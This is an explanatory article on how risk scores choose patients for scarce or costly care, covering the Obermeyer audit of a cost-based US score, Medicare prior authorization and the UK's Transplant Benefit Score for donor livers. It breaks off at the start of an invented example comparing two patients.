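# Healthcare algorithms that recommend which patients get expensive treatment, and how they are overseen

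## How scores decide who gets costly care, and what oversight of them means

Hospitals, transplant services, insurers and public payers use risk scores to help decide which patients receive care that is too scarce or too expensive to give to everyone. That care may be a donor organ, a cancer drug, weekly calls from a nurse or two more weeks in a nursing facility. A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have a bad outcome or high costs. A clinician or a committee usually makes the final decision, at least formally. How much their review matters depends on what the score predicts, who has the power to change its result, and whether anyone has measured if the review works.

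Many of these scores are simple. The Charlson index, which doctors have used for decades, adds up points for a patient's chronic diseases. Others come from machine learning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from a regression on a few fixed numbers to large language models trained on text. The difference matters for oversight because a committee can read a five-line formula but not a neural network, although either can predict the wrong thing.

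### From patient data to treatment

Developers must choose a target, the quantity the model will predict. Hospital databases don't directly record how much care each patient needs, but they do contain billing records, so developers often predict future cost instead. Cost is then a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Liu and colleagues attribute this choice less to naivety than to how institutions produce data, since much health data is collected to support insurance billing. But people who struggle to get care have smaller bills than equally sick people who get it, so a widely used US score based on cost ranked them lower.

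Developers fit a model to the records of past patients. The model estimates a new patient's risk from how similar patients fared under the care they received, which can differ from how they would have fared without it. If doctors treated the most fragile patients aggressively and the treatment worked, the model will rate such patients as safer than they would be without treatment. Liu and colleagues find that models that ignore past treatment decisions are more common in practice than models that account for them.

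The organization then ranks patients by score and offers care, refers patients for it or refuses it depending on which side of a cutoff they fall. The cutoff can be a set score, called a threshold, or the point where places run out. An organization can choose a threshold to fit a budget or by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed case. Either way, the threshold needs to suit the service being offered. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with 100 people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of asking for a service unprompted and a 60 percent chance after an alert. Alerting the 40 with the highest scores produces about 30 requests. A clinic with 40 places would have ten left empty, so it should alert 60 people. A clinic with ten places that serves requesters at random should alert only 30, because beyond that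 point less urgent requests displace urgent ones. In the same researchers' simulations, calibrated to sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40 percent less than the best threshold. A model that ranked patients slightly less accurately overall could also outperform a more accurate one when each used its best threshold.

A clinician makes the final decision and may follow the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. Some organizations also apply rules before the ranking. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Italian community care in which clinical and organizational governance determines who is eligible for each service. The model only ranks the eligible patients, so a high score cannot outweigh a contraindication. If the data include too few comparable patients, the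 system makes no recommendation and refers the case to a professional. The researchers have tested the design only on synthetic data and on real patient records with simulated outcomes.

### Ranking by risk, by cost and by predicted benefit

Most scores in use estimate how ill people are, what they will cost or how likely they are to come to harm. None of these is the same as predicted benefit, the estimated difference a treatment would make to this patient compared with going without it. An invented example shows how far apart the rankings can be. A program has room for two of these four patients:

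| Patient | Chance of a bad outcome without treatment | Chance with treatment | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| B | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| C | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| D | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Ranking by risk selects A and B and prevents 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27 expected bad outcomes. Ranking by predicted benefit selects B and D and prevents 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. Choosing two patients at random would prevent 0.26 on average, so ranking by risk is only slightly better than chance, even though every risk in the table is exactly right. Ranking by cost could be worse than chance. If A and C had the largest bills, it would select them and prevent 0.07.

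The example is slanted because patient A is nearly beyond help and patient D responds unusually well. In much of medicine, the sickest patients do gain the most because they have more risk to reduce. A drug that cut everyone's risk by a third would lower A's risk by 30 percentage points and D's by only 10. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 randomized trials to look for patients who benefit more or less than average. Of the analyses that sorted patients by baseline risk, 23 reported such differences. In 13 of them, the absolute benefit varied with risk while the proportional effect stayed the same, and in five more, high-risk patients also had a larger proportional benefit. In only five was the proportional benefit greatest among patients at medium or low risk. Risk is therefore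 often a decent guide to benefit for a treatment with a proven overall effect.

Risk can be a poor guide to who will benefit from treatment. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a large US trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treating everyone whose systolic pressure was 130 or higher, the usual approach, lowered cardiovascular risk by an estimated 1.65 percentage points, while treating those whom a machine-learning model expected to benefit lowered it by 9.36 points. This comparison comes from looking back at a trial whose original analysis found no significant differences between demographic groups, and it needs to be confirmed in new patients. Outside medicine, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) used a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students to compare ways of choosing whom to remind about renewing financial aid. Focusing on the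 students least likely to renew was counterproductive, and reminding those with a middling likelihood of renewing worked best.

None of this proves that places should always go to the patients who would benefit most. Someone might still give patient A a place, reasoning that a person facing a 90 percent chance of disaster has the strongest claim to the available help. Liu and colleagues accept that putting the neediest first can be a reasonable goal, but they object that institutions often adopt it, or its opposite, without discussing the choice.

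### Why benefit is harder to learn than risk

Anyone can check a risk score by waiting to see what happens to the patients. If the score is accurate, about 300 of every thousand untreated patients scored at 30 percent risk should have the bad outcome.

Predicted benefit can't be tested this way for an individual patient. Suppose *Y*(0) is a patient's outcome without treatment, *Y*(1) is the outcome with treatment, and *X* is everything in the record, with bad outcomes coded as 1 and good ones as 0. Risk without treatment is the average of *Y*(0) among patients with the same *X*. Benefit is the average of *Y*(0) − *Y*(1) among those patients, but nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. If a treated patient survives, for example, nobody observes whether that patient would have survived without treatment.

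Researchers therefore compare groups. A randomized trial makes the comparison fair, but most trials enroll enough people to measure a treatment's average effect and too few to measure its effect reliably for every type of patient. A model that tests many characteristics will find some differences by chance. Selby and colleagues judged the reported differences credible in 87 percent of the analyses based on risk and in 32 percent of those that modeled benefit directly. They acknowledge that their criteria favored the risk-based method by design, because it tests one characteristic instead of many. Still, only 10 of the 41 models that modeled benefit directly had been tested on outside data.

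Hospital records cover far more patients, but some of doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment never reach the chart. If doctors tend to withhold a drug from people who look frail, the drug will seem to work better than it does. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, stress that no test on the data can rule out this hidden confounding and that adding more patients does not reduce it. They suggest that a system should make no recommendation when the plausible range of effects on a patient includes both benefit and harm. Their goal is to improve average outcomes over current practice, without claiming to be right about each patient.

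So an organization that ranks by risk may know perfectly well that benefit is the better target and lack the evidence to use it.

### Medicare and prior authorization

Several of the best-documented disputes over scores come from Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, private plans deliver the benefits under contract and receive a fixed monthly amount per member, adjusted for health and demographics (the law firm WilmerHale, 2025). In *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) count 35 million people in the private plans, 55 percent of those eligible. Because a plan's income is fixed, it keeps what it does not spend. APTA (2022), the US physical therapists' association, quotes a report in which federal inspectors acknowledged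 that this "can create an incentive" to deny care.

Payers refuse care in advance mainly through prior authorization, the requirement that they agree to cover a treatment before it is given. KFF, a US health policy organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, most commonly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare requires it for a short list of services and completed about 628,000 reviews in 2024.

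### Who can check a score, and what they can change

A clinician who weighs a score at the bedside can observe things no database holds, such as how the patient walked into the room, and can override the score on the spot. But the clinician can't see all of the score's errors. Liu and colleagues cite outside tests in which a widely used sepsis alarm missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. A doctor answering those alerts would notice the false ones but receive no list of the missed cases. The doctor also can't change the alert threshold or what the algorithm predicts. When treatment places are limited, an override in favor of one patient also takes a place from another, whom the doctor may never meet.

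US device regulation relies heavily on clinicians to check recommendations at the bedside. Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products qualify. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a product probably escapes device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, especially under time pressure. Experiments have found this bias in clinicians. The National Law Review adds that FDA will consider both urgency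 and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently.

Clinician sign-off is a rule that a recommendation takes effect only when a licensed clinician approves it. At a payer, the recommendation may be to refuse treatment that the patient's doctor has ordered. The reviewing clinician works from the submitted records and the payer's criteria, and can approve or refuse only that one request. If paperwork is missing, a patient who needs the treatment can look like one who doesn't. The reviewer also works for the payer or its contractor, so their independence depends on how that employer sets workloads and treats reviewers who approve many requests.

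Appeals give some idea of how well this check performs. In 2024, by KFF's count, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those, a share known as the overturn rate. This means that about 9 percent of all denials were at least partly reversed on appeal, while 88.5 percent were never appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overturn rate for 2025 at 67 percent, but it covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, so the two rates do not establish a decline. A high overturn rate may mean that reviewers refuse care people need, or that missing documents arrived after the denial. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically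 to an independent reviewer.

Unlike either of these clinicians, a committee that owns the formula can change the target, drop an input, move the threshold or retire the score. It can also ask for results across everyone the score has ranked, including people who got nothing. It is also the natural body to decide whether need or benefit should come first. But it does not see individual patients, and it will miss problems that nobody has tabulated. Liu and colleagues give an example from housing. After evaluations found that a common US questionnaire for ranking homeless people could understate their vulnerability, its developer announced that cities should phase it out, whereas a caseworker who distrusted it could have helped only their own clients.

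Outside auditors, regulators and courts can compare organizations, which no insider can easily do. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. In June 2024 the insurers' denial rates for admission to skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, and they reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. A reviewer handling one file at a time could not have known either number. But the inspector general can only make recommendations, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, did not say whether it agreed with those in the report.

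CMS can set binding rules for the plans, but it has not routinely collected data on denials by type of service, which makes it hard to spot a faulty tool that affects only one kind of care. It is piloting more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. A court can compel a company to hand over internal records and can order a remedy, but only after someone sues, and most patients whose plans refuse a request do not even appeal.

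## A US risk score that used cost to choose patients for extra care

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known outside audit of a health risk score. It showed that a commercial score gave Black patients the same ratings as considerably healthier white patients. The researchers took no money from the manufacturer and did not contact it until they had finished. Working with a large academic hospital, they obtained information that outsiders rarely get: the score's input data, the scores themselves, the quantity the developers had chosen to predict and the patients' later medical records.

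The paper does not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells to hospitals. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### The program and its two thresholds

The hospital used the score to choose patients for a care management program for people with complex needs. Such programs pay for dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment, so a hospital can offer them to only a small share of its patients. The hospital bore some of the financial risk for the patients in the study, which gave it a reason to prevent expensive crises.

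The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the program would help. The hospital did neither for patients below the 55th percentile.

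Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, about 100,000 patient-years in all. All the patients had insurance, mostly commercial. The score is free of racial bias with respect to a later outcome *Y* when Black and white patients with the same score *R* have the same average outcome, or E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]. The researchers tested this for illness and then for cost, and got opposite results.

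### How accurate cost predictions understated illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients also had worse-controlled diabetes, higher blood pressure, more severe kidney failure and more anemia than white patients with the same score. From earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

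The developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, and it did so with almost no racial bias. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

A score can predict cost perfectly and still rank Black patients below equally sick white patients. Suppose, for illustration, that insurers spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000, so they get the same score. A Black patient with four conditions will cost $6,400 and rank below the white patient with four. Better cost predictions cannot close this gap, because patients with an expected cost of *c* have *c*/*s* conditions, where *s* is spending per condition,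 and the group with the lower *s* is therefore sicker at every score.

In the hospital's data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain these differences. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to take time off work or travel to appointments, and that mistrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. They could not measure how much each factor contributed.

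The algorithm did not use race as an input, unlike the kidney-function estimates that later caused a separate dispute, but leaving race out does not remove spending differences already in the target. As quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others, advises developers to look first at what an algorithm predicts. If the target is a biased proxy, the predictions will be biased whatever the inputs, but with the right target, including race might even improve them.

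Black patients got fewer places in the program than their health justified, but a hospital that only counted them would have missed this. They made up 19.2 percent of enrollees and only 11.9 percent of the whole sample, and their average risk score was slightly higher than that of white patients, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20.

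### What a different target changed

To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated swaps between patients. They took the white patient just above a threshold and the Black patient just below it, and exchanged them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

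Later accounts often misreport this figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that changing the target from cost to illness produced the rise to 46.5 percent. The rise came from the swaps, which used each patient's actual conditions, information no model has in advance. Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained three new models, each with a different target and none with race as an input, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

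| Target of the model | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These models perform similarly by the usual measures of accuracy. Each is best at predicting its own target and reasonably good at predicting the other two. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the third. A developer who compared only their accuracy could choose any of them in good faith, without knowing how much the choice affected who got help.

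*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models it trained on a representative US survey to predict which people would have high medical expenses. The paper used statistical corrections to reduce the health gap among the top-ranked tenth of people. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that developers don't need such corrections if they choose a better target to predict, though that requires data on illness that a billing department may not have.

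### What doctors did with the referrals

The hospital asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the ranking. Only 1.3 percent of the sample enrolled, although 3 percent were above the threshold for automatic identification, so being identified automatically did not guarantee a place.

To measure how much the doctors' judgment had changed who was enrolled, the researchers simulated other ways of filling the same number of places. One simulation kept the actual enrollment rate at each score level but picked the patients within each level at random. The resulting group was 18.3 percent Black, compared with 19.2 percent of the patients actually enrolled. Another kept the same rates but chose the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, which raised the Black share to 26.9 percent. Dropping the cost score and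 enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health raised it to 29.2 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, because the difference between 18.3 and 19.2 percent could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.83). The enrollees were also no sicker than a randomly drawn group. They had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent for the random group.

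This was not a clean test of the doctors, because enrollment also depended on where a patient's doctor practiced, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, whether their insurance had lapsed, and human factors that the data did not capture. Some doctors may have passed over very sick patients because they doubted the program would help them. Still, a hospital that counted on its doctors to correct a faulty score would have been relying on a check that made almost no difference to the program's racial makeup.

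The bias was hard for a doctor to notice because it was a difference between group averages at the same score, and a doctor sees one patient at a time. A Black patient with five chronic conditions and a white patient with four could have the same high score, and both would look correctly rated. Nothing in either chart would suggest that one of them should rank higher. Reviewing a whole practice wouldn't help much either. A doctor with 1,000 patients like those in the study would have about 30 above the 97th percentile, of whom about five would be Black, and a difference of one condition would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation among so few people. The doctor would also receive no referrals for patients whom the score had wrongly placed in the bottom 55 percent.

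An explanation of the score would probably not have revealed the problem. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) points out that a standard explanation would have shown that past costs drove a patient's score, but not why costs were lower for Black patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that undertreatment could produce a low score. Training could teach them that, but they would still need someone with data on thousands of patients to tell them how far to adjust each patient's score.

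The 26.9 percent simulation shows that doctors could have helped without knowing about the bias, because it did not use race and only picked the sickest of the patients who had similar scores. But it used a model's ranking of patients across the whole hospital, which a doctor deciding on a single referral does not have.

Doctors might not have chosen better without the score. In a news report on the study, archived in the AI Incident Database (2019), the data scientist Rayid Ghani argued that audits should always compare algorithms with human decisions. Ghani's team had done so in unpublished work on public health, criminal justice and education, and found that the algorithms were biased but the people were more biased. The hospital study can't show whether the same is true of care management, because its doctors saw only patients the score had already selected. *Implementing a hybrid approach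 to select patients for care management* examined how 35 primary care practices identified Medicare patients for such a program in 2013. Patients who had seen their primary care doctor more often were more likely to be selected. If familiarity as well as illness explains this, human selection would also disadvantage people who struggle to get appointments.

### How the company and regulators responded

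The researchers took their finished analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This largely answers the objection that the original finding came from one hospital. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

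Only the company that owned the formula could make such a change, and in 2019 the new index was still an experiment. The researchers said they were working with the company, unpaid, with the goal of including the improvements in a future version.

UnitedHealth was less contrite in public. It told the Star Tribune that the research had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care for hospitals and doctors to address. The model did predict cost well, as designed, and the researchers gave that design as the reason it went wrong. By pointing to the clinical measures, the company put the responsibility for noticing undertreated patients back on hospitals and doctors.

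On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the letter called the results "unlawful in New York" regardless of intent. The state appears never to have announced an outcome. In 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concluded instead that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rules. No court seems to have resolved the disagreement.

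At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, the chair, Senator Wyden (2024), cited Optum's tool while warning about AI that perpetuates racial bias, and Obermeyer testified. CMS had recently told Medicare Advantage plans to make sure, before adopting an algorithm, that it does not worsen existing bias or introduce new bias. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reported that the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello welcomed this instruction but told senators that plans needed more clarity about what counts as proper use.

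That instruction is hard to follow without an agreed test. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that researchers had published several checklists for considering bias but had not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking models in use. The 2019 audit shows why the choice of method matters, because Impact Pro would have passed a test based on cost but failed one based on illness. Newer methods are meant to catch such problems earlier. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a metric for finding bias in a health dataset itself, based on how a model's performance changes as it learns from more data.

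### Whether the patients at highest risk gained the most

Correcting the ranking would give more places to sicker patients. It would make them healthier only if the program helps them, and patients at high risk may not benefit much. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most.

A randomized trial in Camden, New Jersey, published in 2020, gives reason to doubt this assumption. The Camden Coalition ran a nationally famous program for people who were repeatedly hospitalized. Patients qualified if they had been admitted at least once in the six months before their current stay, had at least two chronic conditions, and had at least two other difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use or a lack of social support. The coalition did not use Impact Pro, so the trial tests the strategy of targeting very high-risk patients, not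 the score itself.

The researchers randomly assigned 800 hospitalized patients to the program or to usual care. After patients in the program went home, nurses, social workers and health coaches visited them, took them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits. These patients received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the program group were back in the hospital, compared with 61.7 percent of the control group. After adjustment, the program was estimated to increase readmissions by 0.82 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a decrease of 5.97 points to an increase of 7.61.

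The share of the program's patients with a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrollment to the six months after, but admissions fell about as much among patients who received usual care. Without that control group, the program would have looked very successful. The coalition had enrolled people at an unusually bad time in their lives, and many would have needed less hospital care afterward anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. It is a particular risk for programs that select patients by recent use or cost of care, because many of this year's most expensive patients will not be among next year's.

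The trial could have missed a modest benefit, since the confidence interval includes a reduction of almost 6 points. The program also fell short of its own goals, with only 28 percent of patients receiving both a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven. In its response, *Healthcare hotspotting*, the Camden Coalition stresses that its patients had more complex lives than those in most earlier trials, and that the sample was too small to find effects in particular subgroups. According to AJMC's *Study dissects Camden Coalition results to pinpoint disconnect*, a later analysis found that the program improved the coordination of care, which patients may value, but did not reduce readmissions, where hospitals had hoped to save money.

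In several earlier trials, support after a hospital stay reduced readmissions among Medicare patients by 15 to 45 percent. Most of those patients had used the hospital about half as much as the people in Camden. Such programs might therefore help people at high but not extreme risk, though the patients and programs also differed in other ways. Within the Camden trial, however, patients with two admissions in the previous year did no better in the program than those with three or more. To find out whether benefit rises with a score, a hospital would have to randomize patients across a wide range of scores and compare the effects.

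### The case for predicting cost

Predicting cost is defensible if the aim is to save money. Claims data measure cost well, and a program can't save $30,000 on a patient who would have cost only $5,000. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since care management exists at least in part to reduce spending. Predicting cost was also the industry norm. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

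High spending makes large savings possible but doesn't guarantee them. A hospital that wants to save money should rank patients by how much the program would lower their costs, which a cost score does not estimate. A patient on dialysis, for example, has high costs that a care management nurse can do little to reduce. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programs save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Emergency and hospital costs are therefore a better financial target than total costs. In the researchers' tests, a model trained on those avoidable costs identified more of them than the total-cost model did, and the Black share of its top group was about 50% larger. So even a hospital that cared only about its budget had a reason to change what the score predicted for this program.

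Even a perfect prediction of savings would leave some conflict between saving money and meeting need. A patient who rarely manages to see a doctor may have low costs now, and an effective program will raise them by arranging the tests and treatment the patient has been missing. Ranking patients by predicted savings would put this patient near the bottom of the list. A hospital that wants to reach such patients has to decide that their health is worth paying for, and then choose a prediction target that measures health.

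## The UK score that decides who is offered a donor liver

Since March 2018, the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by predicted benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, runs the scheme. When a liver becomes available, software estimates how much longer each suitable patient would live with that liver than with no transplant. This estimate is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the UK scheme as the first they know of to offer organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit.

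There are too few donor livers for everyone who needs one. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,963 people spent time on the waiting list in the year from April 2023, and 884 of them, or 45 percent, received a transplant.

Before 2018, a liver from a brain-dead donor usually went to the transplant center responsible for the area where the donor died, unless a patient somewhere in the country needed one within days. The center picked one of its own patients, generally the one in greatest need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant asked a working unit to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The UK measures the results of any national scheme from that day, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. This includes everyone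 who died waiting, whereas a service judged only by survival after surgery could improve its figures by avoiding very sick patients.

### Two survival predictions

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as

TBS = *M2* − *M1*

where *M1* is the patient's expected survival on the waiting list over the next five years, and *M2* is expected survival over the five years after a transplant with the liver on offer. Both are averages, expressed in days. If *S*(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive *t* days from now, each *M* is the area under the curve *S*(*t*) from day 0 to day 1,826, the end of the fifth year. A patient expected to live for an average of 300 of those days without a transplant and 1,600 with one would score 1,300. Days lived after the fifth year add nothing to either side.

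NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, the policy in force from October 2025, lists 16 characteristics of the patient and six of the donor. For the patient, they include age, type of liver disease, fluid in the abdomen and several blood tests, plus tumor measurements for people with liver cancer. For the donor, they include age, cause of death and diabetes. The original score used 21 patient and seven donor characteristics, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, but the group that updated it decided to keep only those with a statistically significant effect.

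Statisticians fitted the original models to data from the UK Transplant Registry. They used 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012 to predict survival without a transplant, and 3,484 transplants from the same years to predict survival after one. The waiting-list model is a Cox regression, which starts from a baseline curve for an average patient and raises or lowers the risk according to each patient's characteristics. The statisticians counted removal from the list because of worsening illness as a death.

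Between 2006 and 2012, centers mostly gave livers to the patients in greatest need, so those who left the waiting list for a transplant were often the closest to death. Ignoring this would make waiting look safer than it is. To correct for it, the statisticians gave extra weight to patients who stayed on the list but resembled those who got a liver. For example, if three out of four similar patients had received a transplant, the fourth would count as four people. The weights account only for the characteristics in the model, so other differences between patients could still bias the results.

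### Deaths on the list before and after 2018

Allen and colleagues tested the models on patients whose data had not been used to build them. They simulated three ways of allocating livers: by need (*M1* alone), by survival after surgery (*M2* alone) and by the difference between the two. They judged the difference the best rule when they considered deaths on the waiting list and total years of life together.

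Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (*P* < 0.0001) and survival measured from registration improved (*P* = 0.005). Survival after transplant did not get worse. This is the strongest evidence for the scheme, because giving livers to sicker people might be expected to lead to more deaths after surgery.

The longer record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant after joining the list. Within one year of joining, the share was 10 to 11 percent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since. Within two years, it was 12 to 14 percent before and 9 to 14 percent after. The pandemic accounts for some of the disruption, since NHS Blood and Transplant suspended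 the ranking for over three months in 2020 and four centers closed temporarily the following winter. Survival one year after transplant has stayed about the same.

Even the early improvement may not be due to the score. The UK introduced the score and a single national list on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suspect that the national list helped by sending livers to very sick patients in areas that previously had too few. The simulations compared different scores, but they had to use predicted survival for transplants that never took place.

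### Why cancer patients received so few offers

In March 2023 *The Lancet* published a letter by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They had found that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for people with liver cancer than for otherwise identical people without cancer. Longer predicted survival on the list means a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score.

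The cause is probably that the statisticians fitted one model to 3,859 registrations without cancer and a separate one to 660 with it. The cancer patients tended to have better liver function. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per liter, against 57 in the other group, and 4 percent of them were in the hospital when they joined the list, against 17 percent. Each model could fit its own patients reasonably well and still give nonsensical results when compared with the other. The critics found the problem by running the same invented patient through both models, since reading the coefficients would not have revealed it.

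Two technical choices made the comparison even less reliable. The predictions covered five years, but few patients wait more than two, so there was little data behind the last three years, especially for patients with cancer. The original models also treated every new patient as if they had registered in the earliest year of the data, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The predicted curves varied greatly depending on the year chosen.

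The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed the shortage of offers well before the letter appeared. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which sets liver policy at NHS Blood and Transplant, agreed to form a working unit to update the models. The unit ran 14 simulations and tracked deaths, years of life and how often a cancer patient ranked first. It replaced the baseline waiting-list curves with new ones based on other registries and clinical plausibility, because the UK data could not support the later years. The monitoring led to a correction, but the updated score did not take effect until October 4, 2022, nearly three years after the group agreed to update the models.

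Defenders of the scheme responded in July 2023, including Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. One of these writers had served on the working unit. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the defenders argued that young people with cancer often have stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The reader also cited another letter, which warned that MELD, a simpler severity score that the critics preferred, also has trouble with cancer patients.

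These are good reasons to rank some cancer patients low, but they don't justify the prediction that the critics objected to, that adding a tumor to a patient's record lengthens their expected survival without treatment. Recurrence after surgery should reduce *M2*, the survival expected with a transplant, and the model already includes blood tests that show when a patient's liver is stable.

### A 30-year-old and a 62-year-old

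The five-year limit creates a different problem, which better data on the waiting list would not fix. Suppose two patients are suitable for the same liver (all the numbers below are invented).

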